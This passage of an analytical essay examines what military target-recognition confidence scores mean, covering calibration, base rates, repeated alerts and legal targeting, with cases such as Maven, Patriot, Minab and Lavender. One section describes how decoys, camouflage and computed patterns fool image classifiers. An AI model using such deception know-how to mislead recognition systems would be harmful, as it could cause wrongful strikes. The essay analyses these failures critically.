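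Manson gives a similar example from efforts to put recognition software on small sea drones, where ocean spray on the lens could interrupt the software's tracking of a vessel. She told Bateman that engineers had adapted the algorithms from ones that looked for targets such as tanks in satellite images, using a large new collection of Chinese ship pictures. In demonstrations, the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. The new pictures addressed the change of target, but the training images also have to cover the effects of a wet lens.

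### An object of no known class

Suppose a combine harvester drives into view, and the software's only labels are "missile launcher", "fuel truck" and "crane". None is correct, but a softmax classifier still has to divide a total of 1 among them. One label therefore gets at least 0.33, and by the arithmetic above, it could get 0.93.

Calibration can't help when the software labels a harvester "missile launcher". No harvester is a launcher, so any score above zero is too high. A reliability table would reveal the problem only if the test images included harvesters. Without them, even a perfect table would not show the operator what happens when one appears.

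Developers can add a label such as "other" and train the model to apply it to harvesters, buses, water tanks and whatever else they can collect images of. This works for those objects and for things that look like them, but a war zone also contains objects that nobody thought to include.

Another approach is to use broader labels. A harvester fits neither label in a model that separates launchers from fuel trucks, but it does fit the label "vehicle". Manson describes an early example in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Microsoft found the finer classes in Maven's drone video too hard to tell apart, sometimes because they differed by three pixels, so it reduced the list to people and vehicles. That probably made the labels more reliable, but it also made them less useful, because the military wanted to tell men, women and children apart. Manson stresses that early cases like this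 do not represent the algorithms in use today.

There is still a trade-off between broad and narrow labels. A score of 0.95 can be fair for the harvester if the label is "vehicle", but not if it is "missile launcher". An operator who sees a narrow label should ask what else of that size and shape might be in the area, and whether the software has a label for it.

### An object made to be misread

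Unlike weather, an opponent tries to fool the software, and this changes what a test can establish. Testers estimate an error rate by counting the mistakes in a sample of objects. The estimate holds for later objects if they come from the same mixture. An opponent who knows or guesses what the software looks for can deliberately change that mixture by choosing objects on which the software fails.

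Deception can raise or lower the score. A decoy, which is a harmless object made to look like a target, produces a false alarm. Camouflage makes a target look like something else or blend into the background, so the network mislabels it or draws no box around it. Researchers have repeatedly shown that specially computed patterns can change a network's label for an object that a person still recognizes.

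A good decoy can get a high score because its makers copied the features that cameras and people use to recognise the real thing. For example, if an army hides 10 launchers among 30 decoys that look identical to the sensor, the software might label all 40 "missile launcher 0.95", although each label has only a 25 percent chance of being right. A better network could not tell them apart either, because the images contain nothing that distinguishes them. The operator needs another source of information, such as a different type of sensor or a record of how the object moved, and this helps only if the decoys do not imitate that information too.

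A test can count a detection as correct even when the object poses no threat. In a US Army exercise in 2020, reported by OODA Loop, software scanned satellite pictures, proposed a target and asked soldiers to confirm it. The object was a decommissioned tank. The soldiers judged the detection correct, and it was, because the exercise called for finding a tank. On a battlefield, the same picture could show a wreck or a vehicle left out as bait. A score for "tank" measures how closely an object resembles the tanks in the training images, and a tank without an engine still looks very much like them.

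Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are still camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, where targets are in the open. His figure is an estimate, not a test result, but as a seller of such systems he had little reason to understate what they can do. An operator who judges the software by the boxes on the screen would see only how it performs on targets the enemy failed to hide.

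### Reported accuracy of Maven

The figures journalists quote most often for Maven come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. In the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data came mostly from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. In Nordot's version, the figures are for identifying a tank, and Maven's falls to 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times gives a figure below 30 percent for bad weather or poor visibility.

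These are accuracy figures, so they don't show what confidence score, if any, the software gave the tanks it got wrong. An average score of 0.3 in snow would have given operators fair warning, but scores that stayed at 0.6 or 0.9 would not have. The summaries also omit how many images the test used and how it counted false alarms. "Identifies a tank 60 percent of the time" sounds like a hit rate, but an operator needs the predictive value.

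That difference may explain why earlier reports about Maven seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the first algorithm, sent to the Middle East in December 2017, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its combat trials. But in Somalia, where Maven also began operating that month, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. The drones and the places differed, which could account for the gap. But the same software could also produce both figures in one place. If it finds 80 of 100 real vehicles and also draws 120 boxes around other things, its hit rate is 80 percent, and 60 percent of its detections are wrong.

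The Somali case also suggests that local training data is not enough to make a model reliable. The models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia itself (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*), but they were still unreliable there.

Maven has changed a lot since then. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over its imagery work in January 2023, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven has "high accuracy". MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has set formal evaluation criteria, introduced a standard model card (a document that describes a model and its tests) and accredited two models, one of them from Maven. A model card would be a good place to report accuracy in snow and include a reliability table. But during the 2026 war with Iran, Air Force Times still relied on the 2024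 numbers, which suggests that no newer ones are public. The 2024 numbers are too old to describe the present models, but they show that accuracy in one kind of weather could be twice the accuracy in another.

### What engineers can repair

Engineers can fix these faults to a fair extent, but each fix depends on an assumption that may fail in the field.

Engineers can recalibrate the scores by collecting labelled images from the new conditions, building a new reliability table and rescaling the scores to match. If Simpson's team had done this for the second sensor, a score of 0.9 could have become 0.25. The software would still have been wrong three times out of four, but the operator would have known to expect that error rate. Recalibration depends on having labelled images from the new place, and on the place staying as it was when they were taken. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature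 scaling fitted on clean photographs did little to keep scores reliable once the photographs degraded.

A unit that arrives in new terrain can roughly check the scores with only a few images, by confirming through other means what 20 objects scored 0.9 really were. If the scores are sound, about 18 labels should be right, and the chance of 12 or fewer being right is about 1 in 2,400. A unit that finds only 12 can safely conclude that the scores are inflated. Smaller faults are harder to detect this way. Sound scores would yield 16 or fewer correct labels about 13 percent of the time, so a count of 16 could be bad luck or could mean that only 80 percent of labels scored 0.9 are now right. The check also can't reveal errors on decoys that the unit doesn't recognise, and it doesn't cover targets that the software missed.

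To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their scores. On a familiar launcher, three networks might give 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, for an average of 0.94. On a strange object, they might give "missile launcher" 0.95, 0.35 and 0.20, and the operator can read the average of 0.50 as a warning. In Ovadia and colleagues' comparison, ensembles performed better on degraded images than the other methods tested, and as few as five networks gave most of the benefit, but the scores still became less reliable as image quality fell.

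An ensemble lowers the score only where its members disagree. Networks trained on the same desert images can all learn to rely on sand and then make the same mistake, with an average score of 0.95. Agreement among five such networks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources.

**Detectors of unfamiliar inputs** add a second number that estimates how far an image lies from the training data, and raise a warning when that number crosses a cut-off. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed a simple version in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which uses information that softmax discards. It takes the logarithm of the sum e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ). The result is 4.08 for the original launcher logits and −3.92 after subtracting 8 from each. The two images with these logits shared a softmax score of 0.93, but a cut-off at zero would let the first through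 and flag the second.

In practice, familiar and strange objects overlap in what the detector measures. Engineers commonly set the cut-off so that 95 percent of familiar images pass, which leaves 50 of every 1,000 to raise a needless warning. How many strange objects pass depends on what they are. Engineers assume that strange objects differ from familiar ones in whatever the detector measures, but they can check this only with strange objects they already have. Fang, Li and colleagues showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every setting without some restriction on what those inputs may be. Decoys are the hardest case because their makers want them to look familiar.

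An "unfamiliar" warning from such a detector means that the score beside the box has not been tested on similar cases, so the operator should identify the object by other means. The object may still be a launcher, since a real one under snow can trigger the warning. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, also loses its usual guarantee when field conditions differ from the test data.

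The most thorough remedy is to retrain the model on the new conditions, and the war in Ukraine is the best public evidence that this works. The American software had not been ready for snow or tanks, but it began to find things after it was retrained overnight in early 2022 on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and it became useful within months. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was often passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it passed 267. Manson's sources told her that the Americans identified Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could, and that in one case the Ukrainians hit a launcher 18 minutes after the tip. These accounts describe output and successes but don't include how many of the tips were wrong.

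Retraining requires pictures of the right targets, and those are often scarce. Defense One points out that developers can photograph pedestrians and street lights from every angle, but not Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Many therefore use synthetic images made from real ones. These help if they vary in the ways that real scenes do, but checking this also requires real images.

NGA keeps many models because, as its director told GovCIO Media in *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, models can be tailored to different situations. A model trained on snow should outperform a general one in snow. But a person or other software has to choose the right model for the scene, and a wrong choice creates a mismatch between model and scene, which tailoring was meant to remove.

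Each of these repairs changes the software, so the old test results no longer describe the current system. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the factors that make it hard to generalise from particular tests. A model retrained overnight may well be better, but operators will be using it before anyone has had time to measure how often its predictions scored at 0.95 are correct.

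## How the rarity of targets changes what an alert is worth

Targets are usually much rarer where the operator is working than they were in the test data, so premise 3, that they are equally common, usually fails. Testers need plenty of launchers to measure how well the software works, so they may photograph as many launchers as trucks, while on a real road nearly every vehicle is something else. This leads to two separate mistakes: reading the software's hit rate as the chance that an alert is real, and trusting a score that was well calibrated in testing in a place where targets are scarcer.

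### Reading a hit rate as a predictive value

Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers, and correctly classifies 95 percent of the launchers and 95 percent of the other vehicles.

| | Launcher | Other vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16 percent, are for launchers. The software mistakes one in 20 of the other vehicles for a launcher, but there are 99 times as many other vehicles as launchers, so false alarms outnumber hits by about five to one.

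Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer for any set of rates:

predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Here that is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 0.16.

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise the predictive value to 49 percent, whereas finding all 100 launchers would raise it only to 17 percent. Where targets are rare, an operator should therefore ask how often the software flags harmless vehicles, a figure that advertisements seldom lead with.

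The absence of an alert is much more reliable. Of the 9,410 vehicles the software did not flag, 5 are launchers, or about one in 1,900.

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, work through the same numbers for an airport luggage scanner and also get 16 percent. They write that an officer may get this wrong by not knowing the base rate, by knowing it but ignoring it, or by mistaking the hit rate for the predictive value.

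### How people used each figure

Du and colleagues then tested whether the choice of figure changes what people do. Sixty-one university students took part, and the analysis covers 60 of them. Each sat at a simulated control station for a swarm of drones. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, which stood in for controlling the drones' flight. They also had to report whether a person appeared in any of four photographs from the drones. They could see only one task's display at a time, and switching between the two took half a second.

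An automated detector said "Danger" when it detected a threat and was otherwise silent. In each ten-second trial, a participant could rely on the detector or leave the tracking task to look at the photographs.

Each participant did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. A threat was present in 30 percent of trials, but the researchers did not tell the participants this. The researchers described the same two detectors to three groups, using a different kind of figure for each group. Before starting, participants had to calculate their group's kind of figure correctly from an example, and the figure stayed on the screen throughout.

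| Figures given | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector | Silent trials left unchecked | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% | 47%, then 80% | 10.58, then 12.15 |
| Predictive values of an alert and of silence | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% | 84%, then 91% | 10.97, then 12.22 |
| Hit rate and correct rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% | 38%, then 60% | 9.93, then 11.38 |

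(In the last two columns, the less reliable detector comes first.)

The group given hit and correct rejection rates scored lowest, and the difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant. These participants had shown that they could calculate the rates, so ignorance of the definitions doesn't explain the result. More likely, they had no easy way to work out from those rates the chance that a silent detector had missed something. They kept checking the photographs to be safe, and their tracking suffered.

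The figures made no significant difference to how well participants detected threats, how much they said they trusted the detector, or how often they reported a threat based on an alert alone. All three groups checked alerts often, and some participants said this was partly because the tracking task was boring. The experiment therefore shows that predictive values help people decide when not to check a silent detector, but not that they help people judge an alert, which is the harder problem for someone approving a strike.

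Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance. If no threat is present in 97 percent of silent trials, they reason, a participant need check only 3 silent trials in 100. But silent trials all look alike beforehand, and someone who checks 3 of the 100 at random will probably find none of the 3 missed threats. It is better to check all of them or none, depending on how burdensome a check is and how bad a miss would be. In this game a miss lost a participant at most 5 points, so not checking silent trials was probably right, but an air-defence crew might reasonably check every time.

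The group given overall accuracy earned about the same total score as the group given predictive values, but that may not hold where targets are rare. In the example of 10,000 vehicles, overall accuracy is 95 percent, but only 16 percent of alerts are real. Du and colleagues expect the confusion to do more harm at lower base rates. They suggest repeating the test with the base rate stated, or with whole numbers instead of probabilities.

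An earlier military experiment, published by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in *Human Factors* in 2009, bears on what people do with an ambiguous response. Bryant (2009) summarises it in *Combat Identification (15au)* for Canada's defence research agency. The experiment simulated a device that helps soldiers tell friend from foe. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The device's "friendly" reports were always right. If no reply came, it reported "unknown", and the person could be hostile, neutral or a friend whose transponder had failed.

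The researchers told half the participants the predictive value of the "unknown" response and left the others to learn it from experience. To measure reliance, they calculated each participant's readiness to shoot from how often the participant shot enemies and how often friends. They compared this with the best possible readiness, given the share of enemies and the payoffs in the simulation. Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability on their own, but according to Bryant, those who knew the true figure trusted and relied on the device appropriately.

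The figure stayed correct in the simulation because the share of enemies was fixed, but it would not stay correct on patrol, where that share changes. Suppose one transponder in ten fails. If a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, the device reports "unknown" for 5 friends and all 50 enemies, so 91 percent of the unknowns are hostile. If the soldier meets 90 friends and 10 enemies, it reports "unknown" for 9 friends and all 10 enemies, so only 53 percent are hostile. The device works equally well in both cases, but a soldier who learned the 91 percent figure in the first would dangerously overestimate the chance that an unknown is hostile in the second.

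### Using a calibrated score where targets are rarer

A confidence score has the same weakness, even when it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose testers run the software on 1,000 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles. It gives a score of 0.95 to 190 of the launchers and 10 of the other vehicles. Of those 200 vehicles, 95% are launchers, so the score is calibrated for this test.

The unit then takes the software to a region with 100 launchers and 9,900 other vehicles. The vehicles look the same as before, so the software again gives 0.95 to 19 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the others, which is 19 launchers and 99 other vehicles. Now only 16 percent of the vehicles scored 0.95 are launchers.

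The correction is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 0.95 is odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. In this form, Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

odds that the object is a launcher = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often launchers receive a given score than other vehicles do. In the test, it was 19 percent divided by 1 percent, which is 19. It stays the same in the new region, and only the base-rate odds change. Dividing the equation for the new region by the equation for the test gives the correction:

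corrected odds = odds from the score × (base-rate odds here / base-rate odds in the test)

Half the cases in the test were launchers, so the base-rate odds were 1. When one case in 100 is a launcher, the base-rate odds are 1/99. The corrected odds are then 19 × 1/99 = 0.192, which converts to a probability of 0.192 / 1.192 = 0.16.

This matches the 16 percent in the first example only because the likelihood ratio there was also 19 (a 95 percent hit rate divided by a 5 percent false alarm rate). The hit rate is calculated over all outputs above the threshold, but each output has its own score, so a higher score gives a higher corrected figure. The next table shows the corrected figures for scores from a test in which half the objects were launchers.

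| Score | 1 in 10 are launchers | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 31% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, an output would need a score of about 0.9995 to be right 95 percent of the time. The correction therefore depends on how well testers can tell 0.9995 from 0.995, that is, one error in 2,000 outputs from one in 200. Few military test sets are likely to have enough images for that.

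Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it keeps the labels in the same order. With two labels, it could lower the score for "launcher" from 0.95 towards 0.50 but no further. Engineers have to adjust for the base rate separately. They multiply each label's score by the ratio of that label's share where the system is used to its share in the test, then divide by the total so that the scores again add up to one.

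All this assumes that both launchers and other vehicles look as they did in the test. If the new region is full of tanker trucks that resemble launchers and the test contained hardly any, more than 1 percent of the other vehicles will score 0.95, and even the 16 percent figure will be too high. An operator in a new place often faces both a different scene and rarer targets, and this formula corrects only for the change in rarity.

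### Several high scores for one object

A drone usually films a vehicle for more than one frame, and an operator may feel surer when the software flags it in several of them. How much surer they should be depends on why the software makes its mistakes.

If errors were independent from frame to frame, requiring three frames to agree would remove nearly all the false alarms. In the example of 10,000 vehicles, one frame flags 95 launchers and 495 other vehicles. A second frame would flag about 25 of those 495 again, and a third would leave about one. Roughly 86 of the launchers would be flagged in all three. Each flag would multiply the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by the likelihood ratio of 19, so three flags would give odds of 1/99 × 19 × 19 × 19 = 69 to 1, or a probability of about 99 percent.

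But frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. If the software mistook a tanker truck for a launcher in the first frame, it will probably do so in the next two. In the extreme case, all 495 false alarms and all 95 hits repeat, and the chance that the object is a launcher is still 16 percent after three alerts, the same as after one.

Most cases will fall somewhere between. Suppose 250 of the false alarms come from passing glare and the other 245 from trucks that the software always mistakes for launchers because of their shape. Waiting for alerts in three frames eliminates only the false alarms from glare. Even if the software flags all 95 launchers every time, only 28 percent of the vehicles with three alerts are launchers. The operator has learned something from the repetition, but far less than the multiplication suggests.

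Testers can measure this directly by adding a row to the reliability table for vehicles the software flagged in three successive frames and counting how many were launchers. Without that row, an operator should treat a run of high scores from one camera as a single piece of evidence. The same caution applies to an analyst's agreement if the analyst saw the software's label before the picture.

A different sensor is better, unless the same feature of the object fools both. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The Gulf War Air Power Survey of 1993 (reproduced in part in Frontline's *weapons*) found that most, and possibly all, of these were decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers to the sensors. Some of the trucks had infrared and radar signatures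 indistinguishable from a launcher's, so agreement between the two sensors did almost nothing to help a crew tell such a truck from a launcher.

These were human crews working mostly at night, so the episode gives no error rate for present software. It does suggest that independent evidence would have to show a vehicle doing something a tanker truck can't do, such as firing a missile. Even then, crews had trouble finding the target. Strike crews saw a Scud launch on 42 occasions, and on only eight of them could they find the target well enough to drop weapons on it.

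### The highest scores in a large search

Software can examine far more vehicles than people can, so a natural way to use it is to search a whole country and pass on only the highest scores. A larger search produces more false alarms for the same number of launchers, even though passing on only the highest scores seems cautious.

Suppose there are still 100 launchers, now among a million vehicles. The software gives a score of 0.99 or more to half the launchers and to only one in 10,000 of the other vehicles. The list of top scores then contains 50 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so about two in three entries are not launchers.

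The test might not have revealed this. An error that happens once in 10,000 vehicles has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing among 1,000 other vehicles. The testers would then have seen hundreds of launchers score 0.99 or more, and no other vehicle score that high. The top row of their reliability table would show that 100 percent of these identifications were correct, but in the search only 33 percent would be.

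Sorting by score makes matters worse when the scores contain errors. A truck can reach the top of the list because something in its picture, such as an odd shadow, raised its score. The larger the search, the more such errors can reach the top. A high score is less likely to result from such an error if the operator picked the vehicle at random before scoring it.

This problem arose with the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although Patriot classifies radar tracks, not photographs. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable success. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. Patriot batteries fired on two of those aircraft, and three crew members died.

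Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Yet by the same count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The board did not make this calculation, and it blames several failures, including the very poor performance of a system for identifying friendly aircraft. But it also notes that about 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to such deaths.

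A list of top scores can still be very useful. In the search of a million vehicles, one in three of the 150 on the list was a launcher, compared with one in 10,000 overall, which is an excellent reason to send a drone to look more closely at all 150. But an operator who receives one of those 150 as a single box on a screen can't tell that it came from a search of a million vehicles. Whoever passes on the alert should say how many objects the software searched.

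### When nobody knows the base rate

Commanders rarely know what share of the vehicles in an area are launchers, and the share changes as units move, hide or retreat. Any correction based on that share is therefore uncertain, but using the uncorrected score also requires an assumption about it. An operator who reads 0.95 as 95 percent is assuming that targets are as common as they were in the test, which in the example was half of all vehicles.

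A rough range for the base rate is often enough. Suppose an intelligence officer can say only that between one vehicle in 1,000 and one in 20 is a launcher. A score of 0.95 from the balanced test then means that the vehicle has between a 2 and 50 percent chance of being a launcher. Even at the top of that range, it is no more likely than not to be a launcher, so the operator knows that the score alone can't justify an attack.

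It also helps to ask how common launchers would have to be for an alert to be reliable. For a score of 0.95 from that test to be right 90 percent of the time, about a third of the vehicles here would have to be launchers. An officer who can't estimate the true share may still be certain that it isn't that high.

Simple counts can narrow the range. If the enemy brigade owns at most 20 launchers and the cameras have counted 4,000 different vehicles, no more than one in 200 is a launcher, and a vehicle that scores 0.95 has at most a 9 percent chance of being one. Other evidence can legitimately raise the base rate. If radar has traced a missile launch to a road with 20 vehicles on it, and one of them must be the launcher, the same score means a 50 percent chance. The operator must not then cite the radar trace as further confirmation, because the 50 percent already includes it.

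The base rate can also be estimated from the software's own alerts. If its hit rate is 95 percent and its false alarm rate is 5 percent, it would flag 5 percent of vehicles in a region without launchers. In the first example, it flagged 5.9 percent. Dividing the excess of 0.9 points by the 90-point difference between the two rates gives the correct base rate of 1 percent. However, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the rate in this terrain were 5.5 percent, the same alerts would imply a base rate of less than half a percent.

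Sometimes the plausible range for the share of targets is too wide to help. If launchers might make up anything from 1 to 50 percent of the vehicles in a depot, a score of 0.95 could mean anything from a 16 to a 95 percent chance that a vehicle is a launcher. The operator should report that range instead of choosing a convenient figure within it.

Counting earlier alerts as confirmed targets is the most dangerous way to estimate a base rate. A unit that did this in the first example would record 590 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, when there were only 100. It would then use 5.9 percent as the new base rate and believe that the next alert had a 54 percent chance of being real, although the true figure was still 16 percent. Strike reports can introduce the same error, as the claims of about 100 destroyed Scud launchers would have done in 1991. Only objects that somebody has identified by other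 means should count towards the base rate.

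## What a score does not say about whether a target may be attacked

Suppose a score has passed every check so far, so 98 percent of the objects this model scores 0.98 as trucks in this terrain are trucks. The label still does not settle whether the operator may attack, so premise 4 is false. The model was trained only to tell trucks from other things, and whether an army may lawfully attack a particular truck depends mostly on facts that are not in the picture.

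### From "truck" to "may be attacked"

When a box appears on the screen, it is easy to run four claims together. Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It looks like a truck | The image, and a model tested on similar images |
| It is a military truck | Its type and markings, the vehicles it travels with, where it came from |
| It is in military use now | Recent observation of who drives it, what it carries and where it goes |
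| It may be attacked now | The military value of destroying it, any special legal protection, who is nearby, which weapons are available |

A confidence score for "truck" is evidence for the first claim. A model with finer labels might also provide evidence for the second, if the army's trucks look different from other trucks. The third usually requires longer observation than a single image provides, because a farmer may have bought an old army truck, and a civilian truck may be full of ammunition.

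The fourth claim is legal. The usual standard is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. The first three claims can all be true of an army ambulance, but the law still protects it. An ammunition truck parked outside a crowded clinic may be a military objective, yet be unlawful to attack until it drives away because the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

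Even when a score is very high, the chance that an attack is permitted can be much lower once the other rows of this table are taken into account. In an invented example, the classifier gives an object a score of 0.98 for "truck", and 98 percent of objects with that score are trucks. Of the trucks on this road, 60 percent are in military use, and the law would permit an attack on 90 percent of those at the moment they appear. The chance that the operator may attack this object is 0.98 × 0.60 × 0.90, or 53 percent. A classifier that never mistook anything else for a truck would raise that chance to only 54 percent.

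General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, compared target recognition to a flash-card test on which a gunner must score 90 percent, and expected an algorithm to do better. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that a person who recognises a target also works out why that part of the scene might be a target, which flash cards can't measure. Murray left the decision to fire with the gunner, but a gunner who knows only the name of a vehicle has little to base that decision on.

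A crew can even apply a correct label to the wrong object. Jatho and Kroll recount how the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. The ship's combat system had given the airliner a tracking number and later reused that number for a fighter jet far away. An operator was asked what the contact with the old number was doing and correctly answered that it was a fighter and was descending. The crew thought this described the airliner, which was flying towards the ship, and fired.

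### An outdated label at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the naval base next door, although it had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Officers reportedly turned that entry into target coordinates without checking it against recent images.

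An analyst apparently identified some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the later Pentagon investigation.

The software's role is still in dispute. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) blame people for feeding Maven outdated data. The Pentagon had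 still not published its findings in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts do not mention a confidence score, so Minab is not evidence about calibration, but it does illustrate the third row of the table. "Building" was correct and "military building" had once been correct, but "in military use now" had been false for about ten years. A perfectly calibrated building detector would still have given the school a high score.

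Military Times also reports that Maven uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. The draft relies on the same records used to select the target. If those records list a school as a naval building, the draft can be well argued and still wrong, so an operator should not count it as a second source.

### When the label is somebody's judgement

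A label such as "hostile" or "militant" is an analyst's judgement in both the training and test data. A score such as the "59 percent likely hostile" in the War on the Rocks essay therefore predicts only what analysts would decide, even if it is calibrated.

How far a score is from the true probability depends on how often the analysts who labeled the data were wrong. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated against their labels, and that 70 percent of the people they call militants are militants, as are 5 percent of the people they clear. If those rates are the same at every score, the chance that a person scored 0.9 is a militant is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 64 percent. The reliability table would not show this gap, because it compares scores with the analysts' labels.

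More training data labelled by the same analysts only makes the model better at imitating them. If they tend to suspect men who change phones often, the model will learn to score such men highly, and those scores will count as correct when the model is tested against the same analysts' labels.

"Militant" is also a looser category than those the law uses. According to the ICRC's online casebook, attackers may directly target only combatants, fighters and civilians who are directly participating in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about whether belonging to an armed group is enough to make someone a target or whether the person must also have a fighting role. Under either view, a person whose only link to a fighter is a shared phone is not a lawful target, even if his call records closely resemble a fighter's.

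### Lavender

The best-known reported system for scoring people is Israel's Lavender. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, describes it from the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said it analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on people the army already believed were operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched for others who resembled them. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

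The army denies the central claim. It told Abraham that it does not use artificial intelligence to incriminate people, that its systems are auxiliary tools, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian. But nobody outside the army has published a test of the system, and every figure here comes from the officers' accounts.

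By this account, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found that it had been right in 90 percent of cases. The army then authorised officers to adopt the system's lists without further checks on why each name was on them.

This was better testing than much of what the earlier sections describe. The sample was random and came from the place where the army was using the system, and the test measured the predictive value. With a sample of 300, chance would move the result by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

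The staff counted the system as right when the person it marked was affiliated with Hamas, which had governed Gaza since 2007 and employed police officers and clerks as well as fighters. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and so included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in the training data. Civil defence workers, who rescue people from rubble, have special protection under Additional Protocol I. If the checkers used the term equally loosely, the system could have been 90 percent accurate while marking many people whom the army had no right to attack.

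The 90 percent also belongs to one cut-off, and the cut-off moved. An officer told Abraham that the number of targets depended on where the army set the bar for what a Hamas operative was, and that with a broader definition the machine began to bring up police and civil defence personnel. In an invented example, lowering the bar from 80 to 60 has this effect:

| Rating | People marked | Militants among them | Share |
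|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 60 to 79 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| All from 60 up | 20,000 | 14,000 | 70% |

Although the software and the earlier test would be the same, an officer who still relied on the old 90 percent would be 20 points too confident about the whole list and 40 points too confident about the people the change had added.

Officers looked at each name only briefly. In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer describes spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check catches women marked by mistake, but if nine in ten of the people wrongly marked were men, it would miss nine in ten of the errors. Even if the 90 percent accuracy rate had held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been errors by the army's own standard.

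### Doubt and verification

Additional Protocol I sets a default for cases of doubt and requires attackers to reduce the doubt before they attack.

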